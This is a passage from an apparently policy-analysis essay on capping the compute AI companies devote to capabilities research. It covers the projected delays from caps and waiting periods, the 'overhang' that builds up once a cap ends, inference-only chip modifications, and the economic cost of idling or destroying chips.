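The same efficiency gains usually apply to research agents. After a tenfold improvement, the 10 units allowed for research inference can run as many agents as 100 units could before, and the 60 customer units could run as many as 600 units could before. An inspector who counted chips would find the same reserve as the year before, although it could support ten times as many automated researchers. Experiments may still limit those researchers' progress, as they do in Forethought's model.

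### How much delay a cap might buy

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities research, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to set up a more durable system.

Their estimate assumes that an intelligence explosion is otherwise coming, and it works as a forecast only if companies obey the cap. AI Futures Project expects the explosion soon. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that AI able to replace a company's entire research staff will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows progress. They had moved their forecasts earlier after METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate.

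The exponents used above allow a crude check on the one-year figure. In Larsen and Dean's example, capabilities research takes 66% of compute before any cap. If the exponent is two-thirds, cutting that share to 15% slows research to 37% of its former pace, so seven months of work would take about 19. The cap would therefore delay the explosion by about a year if it were otherwise seven months away. With an exponent of one half, the explosion would have to be about 11 months away for the same delay. Both timings are compatible with a forecast of 2027, though the check ignores growth in companies' fleets, which would shorten the delay.

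A different model, in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), suggests that the growth of compute matters more than its level. Halving the growth rate of compute in this model also halves the growth rate of AI's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that AI can complete. This favours a fixed cap over a percentage cap, because a percentage cap loosens as the fleet grows.

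Taken literally, though, the same relationship means that progress would stop if compute stopped growing, which would rule out a software-driven intelligence explosion from the start. The model is from 2025, when agents did much less of the research, so it is a poor guide to what would happen with fixed compute.

Waiting periods, which keep a new model out of AI research for a set time, would delay progress less than Larsen and Dean's cap, according to estimates by Lifland and by Gould and Bostock (2026) in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

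| Rule | Milestone | Projected delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% cap on capabilities research | Intelligence explosion | About a year | Larsen and Dean |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
| Wait of 60 days | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
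| Wait of 14 days | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| Delaying one pre-training run by six weeks | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |

Gould and Bostock explain that a waiting period does so little because research carries on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Delaying a pre-training run has even less effect, since all the other research continues. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own model, so their results don't independently confirm Lifland's. If that model is wrong about how quickly AI speeds up research, most of the table is wrong too.

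AI Futures Project notes that if research is limited to a constant percentage of compute, most of the extra time comes while AI is still relatively weak. The group would prefer to have that time later, when going too fast is more dangerous and more capable AI could help with safety research.

### When the cap ends

A company can make up much of this delay after the cap ends if it has kept buying chips. Suppose the fleet in the example doubles every year while research compute stays at 30 units. The table shows how much research output would jump if the cap ended suddenly, using the two-thirds exponent.

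| Years under the cap | Fleet | Research compute under the cap | Jump if research returns to 40% of the fleet | Jump if research takes the whole fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 30 | 1.2 times | 2.2 times |
| 1 | 200 | 30 | 1.9 times | 3.5 times |
| 2 | 400 | 30 | 3.1 times | 5.6 times |
| 3 | 800 | 30 | 4.8 times | 8.9 times |

After three years under the fixed cap, the company can speed up its research almost fivefold by returning to its earlier split between research and customers, with 60% of its chips still serving customers. A 60% floor on the share serving customers would leave a much smaller jump, because research compute would have grown with the fleet. Even switching the whole fleet to research when the floor ended would raise research output by a factor of only 1.8. The fixed cap holds research back far more while it lasts, but its drawback is the larger jump afterward.

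Calero calls this build-up an overhang. Chips keep getting better during a slowdown, and researchers outside the restricted companies keep finding better algorithms. When the slowdown ends, a company can therefore train a much stronger model for the same money, and progress "snaps back" towards where it would have been.

This is why Calero thinks the timing of a slowdown matters a great deal. Suppose there is a range of capabilities in which preparation is especially useful, because AI is close enough to being dangerous that researchers can study the problem but not so close that it is too late. A six-month pause well before that range delays AI's arrival there by six months at most. If progress is still catching up after the pause when AI reaches the range, society will have less time there than it would have had without a pause. Calero would start the slowdown before the range and continue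 it until AI has passed through.

An overhang also makes a cap harder to enforce. As the cost of reaching a forbidden capability falls, more companies and countries can afford to try, and each has more to gain by breaking the rule. Calero tentatively expects that a long cap would also slow progress in hardware, in which case the overhang might be smaller than the table implies.

AI Futures Project worries that unused compute would become "dry tinder" for a very fast takeoff after an agreement collapsed. It is more concerned about international agreements, which might last for decades, than about domestic rules. It expects the United States could slow down alone for at most a year or so before China caught up, which would leave less time for chips to accumulate.

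Calero's main remedy is to let the cap rise at an adjustable rate, with a tax on research compute below it. If the cap in the example had risen by 50% a year from the start, research compute would have reached about 101 units after three years. Returning research compute to 40% of the fleet would then have roughly doubled output instead of raising it almost fivefold. But the company would have done more research in those three years, and a gradual increase would not help if a court or a new government suddenly ended the cap.

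A physical restriction could outlast the rule. *AI 2040*, AI Futures Project's plan for an international agreement, includes modifying chips so that they can only run inference. In the 100-unit example, the company could then use its 60 customer units to run research agents but not to train models. With ρ at −0.4, the restriction would reduce the potential increase in output from 2.1 times to 1.7 times. It would be a much better safeguard if agents can't achieve anything without more experiments, as one of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates suggests.

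*AI 2040* also proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", under which a country that broke the agreement would risk losing its chips. AI Futures Project considers this less important for a domestic rule.

### The cost of idle and destroyed chips

The obvious reply is that chips that serve customers are far cheaper to keep than chips that serve no one. If the company in the example switched off its 60 customer units, it would lose $60 billion of sales a year and save very little in running costs. Its customers would lose a service worth more to them than the $60 billion they pay for it. Destroying the chips would add the cost of replacing them.

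Switching chips off doesn't remove the reserve either. An idle chip is easier to divert to research than a busy one, because the company loses no revenue and breaks no contract. Millions of people would notice within hours if the company took 60 units away from customers, but perhaps only an auditor would notice if it started 60 idle units. On this point, a research cap that lets companies sell their spare capacity is both safer and cheaper than one that leaves it unused.

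Destroying chips removes the reserve, and whether it is worthwhile depends on how much harm that prevents. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that the cap fails and the company switches its customer units to research. Going without those units costs $60 billion a year, or an average of $1.2 trillion for each switch prevented. That is far too much to pay if a switch would only bring better products forward by a few months, but someone who thinks a switch could lead to human extinction might consider it cheap.

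AI Futures Project fears that outcome, but it regards shutting down most of the world's AI chips as a costly fallback for countries that reach an agreement before they have better ways to verify it. If countries prepared in advance, it would prefer the inference-only modifications, which would let the chips keep serving customers.

Some supporters of pacing want to keep a reserve. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts America's advantage over China in AI compute at about nine to one, and argues that this increasingly translates into faster research. AI Futures Project likewise wants the United States to be able to speed up again if China is about to overtake it. At a nine-to-one ratio, if China has 100 units of compute and uses 60 for research, the United States has 900. It could limit research to 15% of them, or 135 units, and still use more than twice as much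 compute for research as China.

Parrack also considers the objection that China might pool its compute when American companies can't. If five American companies split those 135 units equally and kept their results from one another, each would have only 27, less than half of China's 60. The United States might then need its reserve sooner than the national totals suggest, and American companies would have a strong argument for lifting the cap.
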